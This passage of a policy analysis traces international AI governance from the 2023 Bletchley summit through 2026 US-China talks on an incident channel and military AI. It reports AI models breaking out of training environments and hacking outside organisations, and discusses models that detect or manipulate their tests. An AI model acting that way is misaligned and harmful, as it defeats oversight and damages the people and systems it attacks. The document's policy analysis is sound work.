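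AI is useful across nearly the whole economy, so countries would give up more by limiting it than by limiting a weapon. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted many countries by offering them help with nuclear power. An AI treaty could likewise offer members safe systems, chips or a share of the profits. But a country can use nuclear power without making bomb material, and inspectors can usually tell whether it is making any, whereas the frontier AI model that designs medicines may be the same one that a government wants to restrict.

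The last difference is in how clearly leaders see the danger. Kennedy put the odds of the Cuban crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher, and Finke argues that such beliefs persuaded states to accept intrusive inspections. Finke assumes that governments negotiating an AI agreement would be about as worried, partly because leading AI figures in the United States and China signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. The signatures are good evidence of what some experts believe, but weak evidence of what presidents believe. The presidents who agreed to limit nuclear weapons had already seen what a nuclear bomb did to a city.

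## How multilateral AI talks have fared since 2023

Governments began to discuss the dangers of frontier AI before any disaster forced them to. In November 2023 Britain invited ministers, scientists and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park, and persuaded the United States and China to sign the same declaration. Three more summits followed in just over two years. At the fourth, about three times as many governments signed, but frontier safety, the main subject at Bletchley, was only part of one of seven themes.

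### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits' first organisers hoped to strengthen the science of frontier risk, give companies a place to present and improve their safety plans, and build towards cooperation on risks that cross borders. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes these aims in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI.

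Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised only to study the risks together and write their own policies. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of like-minded governments and leading companies, which did not include China, reached a firmer agreement that states would help to test models before release.

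At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement agreeing to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign, and has said little publicly about why. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. This is the strongest promise from any of the summits, but it is voluntary, and each company sets its own threshold.

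France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to attract investment. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was in Paris, recounts that researchers and companies had to present their work on security threats in nearby hotels, and that the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. The Times reported that the United States had ruled out any mention of existential risk, environmental damage or the United Nations in the final statement. The United States then refused to sign anyway, and many observers attributed this to the text's language on diversity and inclusion. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain also refused, but because the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not say enough about national security.

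The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the largest. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million visitors (Wired-Gov, *Do AI summits work?*, 2026). In the same commentary, Chatham House staff predicted little progress on governance and thought smaller meetings more promising. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the summit's declaration, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Companies also promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. This work is useful, but they had promised much more in Seoul.

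| Summit | Who signed | Who refused, and why | Frontier safety in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, 2023** | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major power | Main subject |
| **Seoul, 2024** | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | China, with little public explanation | One of three themes, with innovation and inclusion |
| **Paris, 2025** | About 60, including China and India | United States, reportedly over diversity language; Britain, because the text was vague on governance and security | A sentence praising the earlier summits |
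| **New Delhi, 2026** | More than 80, including the United States, China and Britain | No major power | Part of one theme in seven |

The decline had causes other than the extra signatories. France had changed the agenda before anyone was asked to sign, and Donald Trump's election had brought in an American administration that wanted AI to develop faster. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to return the summits to Bletchley's aims. A meeting that covered extreme risks, investment and social harms together would probably dilute all three, and Washington might accept narrow talks about security more readily than broad ones about regulation.

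### Who sits where, and what they can decide

Summits have no permanent staff or powers, so governments have also been building longer-lasting bodies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts several such efforts within about six weeks of 2026.

The United Nations has the widest membership. Its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Governments discussed the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, to which the UN invited all 193 of its members. The Dialogue cannot bind anyone, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.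 The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to Geneva, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. In February, the United States and Paraguay had cast the only votes against appointing the panel's members.

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies that does not include China. Its leaders can make political promises, but each has to carry them out at home. At Évian in June 2026, they had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. They also discussed sharing information about incidents. But their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme for developers to report how they manage risks, even though G7 ministers had updated it just the month before.

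China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials present it as a place for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation. In a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, experts described it as closer to an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined. Their remarks were anonymous and came within days of the signing, so they are better evidence of how outsiders first saw the organisation than of what it will do.

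National AI safety institutes do more technical work. In November 2024 the institutes of nine countries and the EU formed an international network to test models jointly and make their methods comparable. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and narrowed its stated purpose to the science of measuring what models can do. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The narrower purpose probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, which China has still not joined.

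The network can agree on testing methods, but it cannot make a company hand over a model or stop a release. The American centre has testing agreements with five leading developers. However, a June 2026 presidential order on early government access to new models gave the lead to the Treasury and the security agencies and left the centre's parent agency with only a consultative role. The American officials in the network may therefore not be the ones who learn most about the newest systems.

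### Choosing a friendlier forum

The United States and China have each begun to build their own, more favorable forum. Carnegie researchers had warned that this might happen where international bodies overlap.

The United States held a summit of its supply-chain coalition, Pax Silica, on 25 and 26 June 2026. Ten new partners joined, bringing the total to 24, and 34 other countries signed an American statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Less than two weeks later, Washington sent a much lower-ranking delegation to Geneva. China argues that the UN should be the centre of AI governance. Its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told a meeting in September that the UN should be the main channel for AI standards, the Chinese financial outlet Yicai reported. By then China had also gathered 29 signatures for an organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

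The United States and China can each run their own groups while supporting the UN, and neither has broken any rule, but the practice gradually damages shared forums. Whoever convenes a meeting has the most say over its agenda, so American meetings concentrate on growth and supply chains, and Chinese meetings on access and development. A government that dislikes a forum's agenda can send its ministers to other meetings without openly opposing anything. The forum still meets, but without the member whose agreement matters most. Both countries take part in the Geneva Dialogue, the summit series and the G20, but frontier safety takes up at most part of the agenda in each.

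Companies can exploit divided rules too. In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images of real people, including minors, every hour. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain and France opened or widened investigations, and India and Brazil issued demands. xAI responded by blocking such images only where they were illegal. Nearly every government involved thought the images were wrong, and the rivalry between the United States and China had little to do with the failure. Regulators had no arrangement for acting together, and better relations between the great powers would not create one.

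Some work can continue in overlapping clubs when the UN is deadlocked, and a clean split into blocs is less likely because many countries belong to more than one club. The EU, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and pressed for independent scientific evidence in Geneva in July. Joining a club also does not always signal loyalty. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about their access to American models after the US government delayed the release of an Anthropic model.

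### More signatures, weaker promises

When a group decides by consensus, its text can be no stricter than its least willing member will accept. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10, and the United States would accept at most a 1, China a 3 and everyone else a 6. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for everyone else. Multiplying strictness by the share of computing power covered gives a rough idea of what each possible group of countries could achieve.

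| Who agrees | Strictness | Computing power covered | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Everyone except the United States | 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 6 | 10% | 0.60 |
| Everyone, if the United States would accept a 3 | 3 | 100% | 3.00 |

The strictness scores are invented, and the product does not measure safety. It also leaves out the chance that American and Chinese companies would follow strict foreign rules to sell abroad. But it shows why neither a wide, weak agreement nor a strict one among the remaining countries would achieve much, and why a small change in the American position would matter more than dozens of new signatures.

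Innovation ministers from the G20, which includes both AI powers, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced that all 20 members had agreed on a statement, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). In it, the ministers called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, and affirmed that consumers would decide which AI models were best through free competition (G20, 2026). The accompanying *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) favour existing rules for each industry over new ones and promise only voluntary cooperation. Neither text deals specifically with the dangers of frontier models.

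China's signature on this statement is weak evidence that China and the United States are moving closer. At about the same time, China accepted only part of a G20 finance ministers' statement because it objected to language on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). China was evidently willing to hold out when a text affected its interests, and it had little reason to do so over the AI statement.

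The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in July OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later found its own models had compromised three organisations that month. The ministers' texts of 2 September contain no response to events of this kind, which is discouraging for anyone who expects incidents to bring governments together. However, officials negotiate such documents for months, so the incidents may have come too late to affect them.

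Reluctant great powers are only part of the explanation, because most governments have other priorities. In more than 1,500 written submissions to the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with acquiring skills, computers and the means to regulate) first. Most other groups put safety first. A forum of 193 states will therefore tend to discuss access to AI even when no great power is obstructing the talks.

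However, small groups do not always make strong commitments. The G7 countries are relatively friendly with one another, yet at Évian their leaders did not even endorse their own voluntary reporting scheme. The best evidence that wider groups agree to weaker commitments comes from Bletchley, where two groups with mostly the same participants met in the same week under the same host. The wider group, which included China, agreed on a description of the risks, while the narrower group agreed on testing.

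### China's objection to exclusive groups

Chinese officials and researchers have objected for years to rules that small groups of countries write and then expect others to follow. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), an earlier report from the World Internet Conference, calls for a system centred on the UN. It argues that export controls and "technological blockades" reflect a zero-sum mindset that leaves countries less able and willing to join safety work. Chinese institutions did most of the writing, and many contributors work for Chinese companies or state bodies, so the report is a good guide to Chinese thinking, although Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critic of the Paris summit, co-led it from Cambridge.

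Much of the objection is fair. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. People in those 118 countries can still be harmed by a cyberattack that uses a model built elsewhere. Chris Alden and Kenddrick Chan of the London School of Economics think the G7's code of conduct offers a more concrete way forward than broader efforts do. But in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, they also list the familiar criticisms that "club governance" leaves countries out, can harden into blocs, and can prompt outsiders to set up parallel organisations. They connect China's proposed organisation with this pattern, while noting that China has not explicitly described it that way.

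The criticism applies most strongly to the network of safety institutes. The network is meant to make tests comparable, yet it leaves out China, which has the second-largest frontier AI industry. China has its own association of safety bodies, with testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai, and its experts called for cooperation in Paris. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched a separate international initiative to pool tests and benchmarks. If the two efforts develop different methods, American and Chinese officials may disagree about whether a model is dangerous simply because they measured it differently. The network's members have reason to be cautious, since a test for dangerous abilities can reveal how to produce them, but they could share the less sensitive methods first.

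The objection is much weaker for limits on training. Such limits depend on two countries and a few chip suppliers, and including another 190 governments would not make those two more willing. A UN forum that works by consensus and has no inspectors also requires very little of China. Exclusion cannot explain every missing Chinese signature either, since China attended the talks in Seoul and chose not to sign.

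### Scientists still work across the divide

The most durable product of the Bletchley summit is a scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, which informed discussions in New Delhi. The American government backed the first edition but not the second, though American scientists still took part.

In May 2026 Singapore brought together researchers for a follow-up to a meeting held a year earlier. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. The list of contributors includes no American government body.

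The contributors agree on some difficult subjects. They want tests that still work when a model can detect them, clear red lines for abilities that would let a system undermine human control, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. They also want better safeguards for open-weight models, which they estimate are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

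Scientists from rival countries can evidently still agree on what the dangers are, which suggests that fragmentation has not damaged every kind of cooperation. Some of their work has reached governments. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that Chinese AI law now uses the safety report's three categories of risk. Negotiations go faster when both sides already use the same terms, and earlier groundwork helped the 1963 test ban in the same way.

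Scientific agreement is easier to reach, though, because the parties give up so little. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that their paper is not a policy document, and that sharing a research agenda benefits everyone with almost no competitive disadvantage. A limit on training would put those who accepted it at a severe disadvantage. They also point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them, which more research will not provide.

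### What middle powers could do

Middle powers are countries with money, expertise and diplomatic influence but no frontier AI industry to match America's or China's. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) proposes "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let a country develop and use AI in line with its own interests. Such strategies may protect individual countries, but they do little to advance joint rules and, if successful, would add centres of power. Chatham House's later *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds these countries increasingly aware that they need to cooperate, and recommends that Britain help them do so.

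Middle powers can act as go-betweens. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests Singapore, which has good relations with both Western and Eastern powers and once helped bring them together on cybersecurity. It has since hosted the talks behind the Singapore Consensus. Middle powers could also run shared services. Just Security proposes that the national institutes, together with China's, commit to exchanging data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. Regulators would then have to respond as far as their own laws allowed. Such a system might have produced a more coordinated response to Grok, even without American help. Neither mediation nor shared services needs a new treaty.

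The most ambitious plan is British. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
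- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can trust that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second guardrail corresponds to incident reporting and the third to common safety tests, the two least demanding kinds of international agreement. The plan would not limit training. Burnham is also opening the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute to other countries. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, although schools, hospitals and councils will share the money.

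Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but warns that Britain needs the United States and China on board. That is a demanding condition, given the deadlock Wilkinson and colleagues described in March. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico reporting, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" in its headline and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Without the United States and China, the coalition's members would have about a tenth of the computing power that the UN panel counted.

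Most of the governments Burnham has to persuade agreed in Chapel Hill to make their own policies. Incident reporting is probably the easiest guardrail for them to accept, since the G7 has already discussed it and American officials have announced an incident line with China. Independent checks would be harder because companies would have to open their models and rivals would have to trust the people who examined them.

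Governments could promise in Manchester that people will stay in control of AI, as the first guardrail requires, but they would have no way to know whether they were keeping that promise unless the science of AI safety improved. Britain's AI Security Institute has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

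## What the United States and China have agreed about AI

Britain's plan needs the support of the United States and China, which have held their own talks about AI, with long gaps, since 2024. The two governments have published only a few sentences about what they agreed. Most of the bigger claims in the news come from one side's remarks to reporters.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the only round of Biden's presidency in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and published no joint text. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology. The American team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a specialised channel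 for managing risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China saw them more as one way to steady the wider relationship, like earlier talks on climate.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so it is better documented than most later claims. It covers only the decision itself, so AI could still analyse signs of an incoming attack or recommend targets. Giving an officer three minutes to approve a machine's advice would arguably satisfy the wording. Neither government offered the other a way to check that people remain in control.

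### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments. Trump told Fox News that they had talked about guardrails, but the White House had not confirmed the dialogue when the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reported on China's announcement.

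That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute. China's official list of what the leaders agreed in September includes no such protocol.

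Citing Reuters, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the two countries' trade negotiators had taken over coordination of the new AI talks. The negotiators already met often, which made them a more dependable channel than the diplomats and science officials of 2024. The researchers also expected the change to shift the talks towards trade questions such as export controls.

### Washington, September 2026

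Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round (Securities Times, 2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He wanted to discuss risks including AI agents that had escaped control (Sing Tao Daily, 2026).

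On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. Standing beside Trump later that day, Xi said that AI development should always remain under human control. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's account of their talks, Xi also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

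Each government then published its own list of results. AI is seventh of the eight items on China's list. The table compares the two lists' passages on AI, using the texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and Xinhuanet's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
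| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incidents** | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The two versions match on substance, which the governments did not achieve after Geneva, but they have small differences that could matter. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", yet China's text uses "AI" throughout. As researchers usually use the term, "SI incidents" would be a very small category, but the Trump administration uses it for all AI, so the two texts probably cover the same events. Officials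 would still need to settle what the term covers before an emergency.

The larger gap is that neither text defines an incident. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, neither text would establish whether Washington had to tell Beijing, how soon, or what it had to disclose. Berkowitz noticed the same problem when the White House published its version.

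Within days, officials on each side had set limits on the dialogue. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was willing to keep talking with the United States (National Business Daily, 2026). These positions are compatible only if the bilateral talks stay modest.

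### Shenzhen, November 2026

Officials on both sides wanted the November exchange to fill in the details. The Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian cited people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been short in September (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 2026). It listed three subjects for November. The first was discussing how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. The second was settling which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government failed to report. The third was giving more countries a voice in the discussion.

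In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave a shorter list. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

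Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump named "super intelligence" as a field for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but Xinhua's account contains no such agreement. Euronews' headline the same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), suggests that Trump's position had changed little.

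The most striking result was an understanding on military AI, which Bessent announced on American television a day later. He first said that people would take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the same interview he spoke only of not starting a "major military operation" without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Only the first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target. Xinhua's account does not mention military AI, and neither government had explained how the understanding would work by 28 November, when Udinmwen (2026) wrote *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Until China confirms it, the understanding is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

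It is unclear whether officials also held the promised round of the AI dialogue. Xinhua's report on the summit does not mention one. On 24 November the Chinese financial outlet Caixin published an essay on the dialogue, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), with a caption that still described the next exchange as due that month. Bessent, who leads the American side, travelled to Shenzhen with Trump, so the governments may have counted the summit itself as the exchange. They have not named a delegation or announced any result from a separate session. It is also unclear whether anyone is yet on duty at either end of the incident channel. The next opportunity to clarify both points is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

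### How far the agreements reach

The United States and China have begun work on incident reports, the first level on the four-level scale that ends in a joint halt, and have talked about the second level.

| Level | In both governments' texts | In one side's remarks only | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident reports** | A communication channel | Prompt warnings of serious incidents (United States) | Definition, deadline and known staff |
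| **Common safety tests** | An exchange of views on risks | An exchange of testing methods (United States) | Shared tests and accepted results |
| **Verified limits on training** | Nothing | Nothing | Limits and inspections |
| **Joint halt** | Nothing | Nothing | Every element |

Bessent's plan includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The statements about nuclear and military decisions fall outside this scale because they concern how armed forces use AI rather than how developers build it.

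An exchange of testing methods would be the most useful next step. Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes that the two countries also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Both countries have voluntary schemes they could start from. The United States has the early-access scheme from the June presidential order. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have published a framework under which developers test for extreme dangers first. Neither government has offered to accept the other's results.

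### Why they started talking

The timing suggests that alarm was part of the reason. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that senior officials in both countries grew more worried about AI after April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Beijing summit took place a month later. The September talks followed the July incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems, and the American proposal for a notification system is well suited to that kind of danger.

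A government would often want to use such a system out of self-interest. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese power stations, Washington would urgently want Beijing to know that it was an accident. The 1963 hotline served a similar need. The incentive is much weaker when an incident stays inside one country, because reporting it would mean admitting a weakness to a rival who might otherwise never hear of it. Governments are therefore likely to use the channel to warn of accidents that have already crossed a border, and less likely to report the early near-misses from which both sides could learn most.

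The fear of cyberattacks that supports the hotline can also intensify the competition that makes it necessary. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

Some former American officials favour talks less for cooperation than for what they reveal about China. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, said in July that dialogue gives the United States a view of China's progress and failures in AI. Refusing to talk, she argued, would mean losing the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing good reason to reveal little, since the United States could exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman identified a more serious form of this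 danger in weapons inspections.

Chinese commentators told their readers in July that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported. There is some evidence for this. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But the explanation is also flattering to Chinese readers, and a gap in test scores is only a rough guide to how many months ahead the American models are.

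The leaders' own interest may have mattered most. Every step since 2023 has come out of a meeting between the two countries' presidents, including the single round of talks in Geneva, which took place long before Mythos. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, told an audience in October that Chinese officials can engage only with a "green light from the top in China". The process can therefore start quickly but also lapse easily, as it did after Geneva.

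Relations were also better in some areas than the rivalry over AI suggests. In May, Xi warned Trump of a possible conflict if they mishandled Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, but at the same summit China promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, the Georgian outlet Commersant reported. In September the governments announced $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The AI talks are good evidence that two countries can compete hard over a technology and still discuss its dangers, but weaker evidence that the discussions would survive open hostility, since they haven't yet taken place under it.

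### What Chinese officials say about frontier risk

Xi's promise to keep AI under human control requires no sacrifice from China and does not define "control". Roytburg points out that it closely echoed speeches at the UN Security Council a day earlier and let Beijing look responsible while Trump was rejecting new rules. Other Chinese statements are more specific. According to GCSP, the safety framework of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has a separate tier for advanced systems, starting at around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training. South Korea uses about the same figure. This threshold for extra scrutiny is a hundred times higher than the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training.

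In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

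Sheehan is judging the outlet's rank and the strength of the wording. An essay in a party journal shows that Chinese officials may now discuss loss of control openly, and it gives them a reason to raise the subject with Americans, but it does not commit China to anything. Warnings about global danger also support China's long-standing case for giving the UN the main role. Still, if a government really feared losing control of its own systems, its situation would be closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. It would prefer to cooperate if it expected the other side to do the same, so reassurance would help a lot. A concession such as allowing outside testing of a leading Chinese model would be better evidence of that fear than any essay.

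### Reasons to expect little

The September texts require the two governments to talk and to set up a channel, but not to use it. A government could hide every incident in its laboratories without violating the texts, and the other could not easily find out because neither has agreed to any form of verification.

Both governments may also lack the staff to do more. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds, reconcile economic and security interests and authorise next steps. The Treasury leads the talks for the United States, rather than the centre that tests models. James Andrew Lewis, a former negotiator with China, said at Brookings that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage because the two sides see the risks differently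 and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

Other disputes could end the talks. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military talks. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. At Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, Xi again told Trump to avoid "major setbacks" over Taiwan. Crisis channels can also fail during a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

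The officials who run the AI dialogue also negotiate tariffs. This overlap has helped the dialogue, but it is also a danger, because a collapse of the tariff truce would put the two delegations at odds over everything at once. The leaders left the truce's future for Miami. The dialogue has survived one small test. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip restrictions, and China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in response to a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains (China News Service, 2026). Xi and Trump still discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen.

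Sheehan was more hopeful than Lewis at Brookings, though his aims were modest. He wanted technical exchanges on problems such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, and how to build a sealed environment that will contain it. These exchanges would not require either country to promise restraint. Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which officials discuss incidents that are already public and add more over time. This would at least show whether both sides understand the same event in the same way.

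### An agreement without trust

Nine days before the Washington summit, Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once led Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist finance, argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that an effective agreement does not need trust. In Wagman's view, the two governments only have to agree on which outcomes would be catastrophic for both, which warning signs would come first, and which kinds of development would slow or pause when those signs appeared. They could still disagree about values and how fast AI should advance.

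Wagman suggests five possible signs:

- AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself.
- Models make more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests.
- Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities.
- A developer's use of compute jumps unusually.
- Developers adopt methods that leave people much less able to see what their systems are doing.

The brakes would apply before a model gained the dangerous ability. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable and have consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice.

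The logic is sound in a simple prisoner's dilemma, and it does not depend on trust. Each side does better by honestly holding back if both would detect a secret advance in time at least one time in three, or two in three if the rivalry sharpens. Several weak signs together can reach that rate. Suppose a secret project had a 20 per cent chance of revealing itself through each of Wagman's five signs, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, just enough even in the sharper rivalry. But a government that hid a project in one secure site would probably hide all five signs together. In the worst case, the signs would all appear together or not at all, and the chance of detection would stay at 20 per cent, too low to deter cheating even in the milder rivalry.

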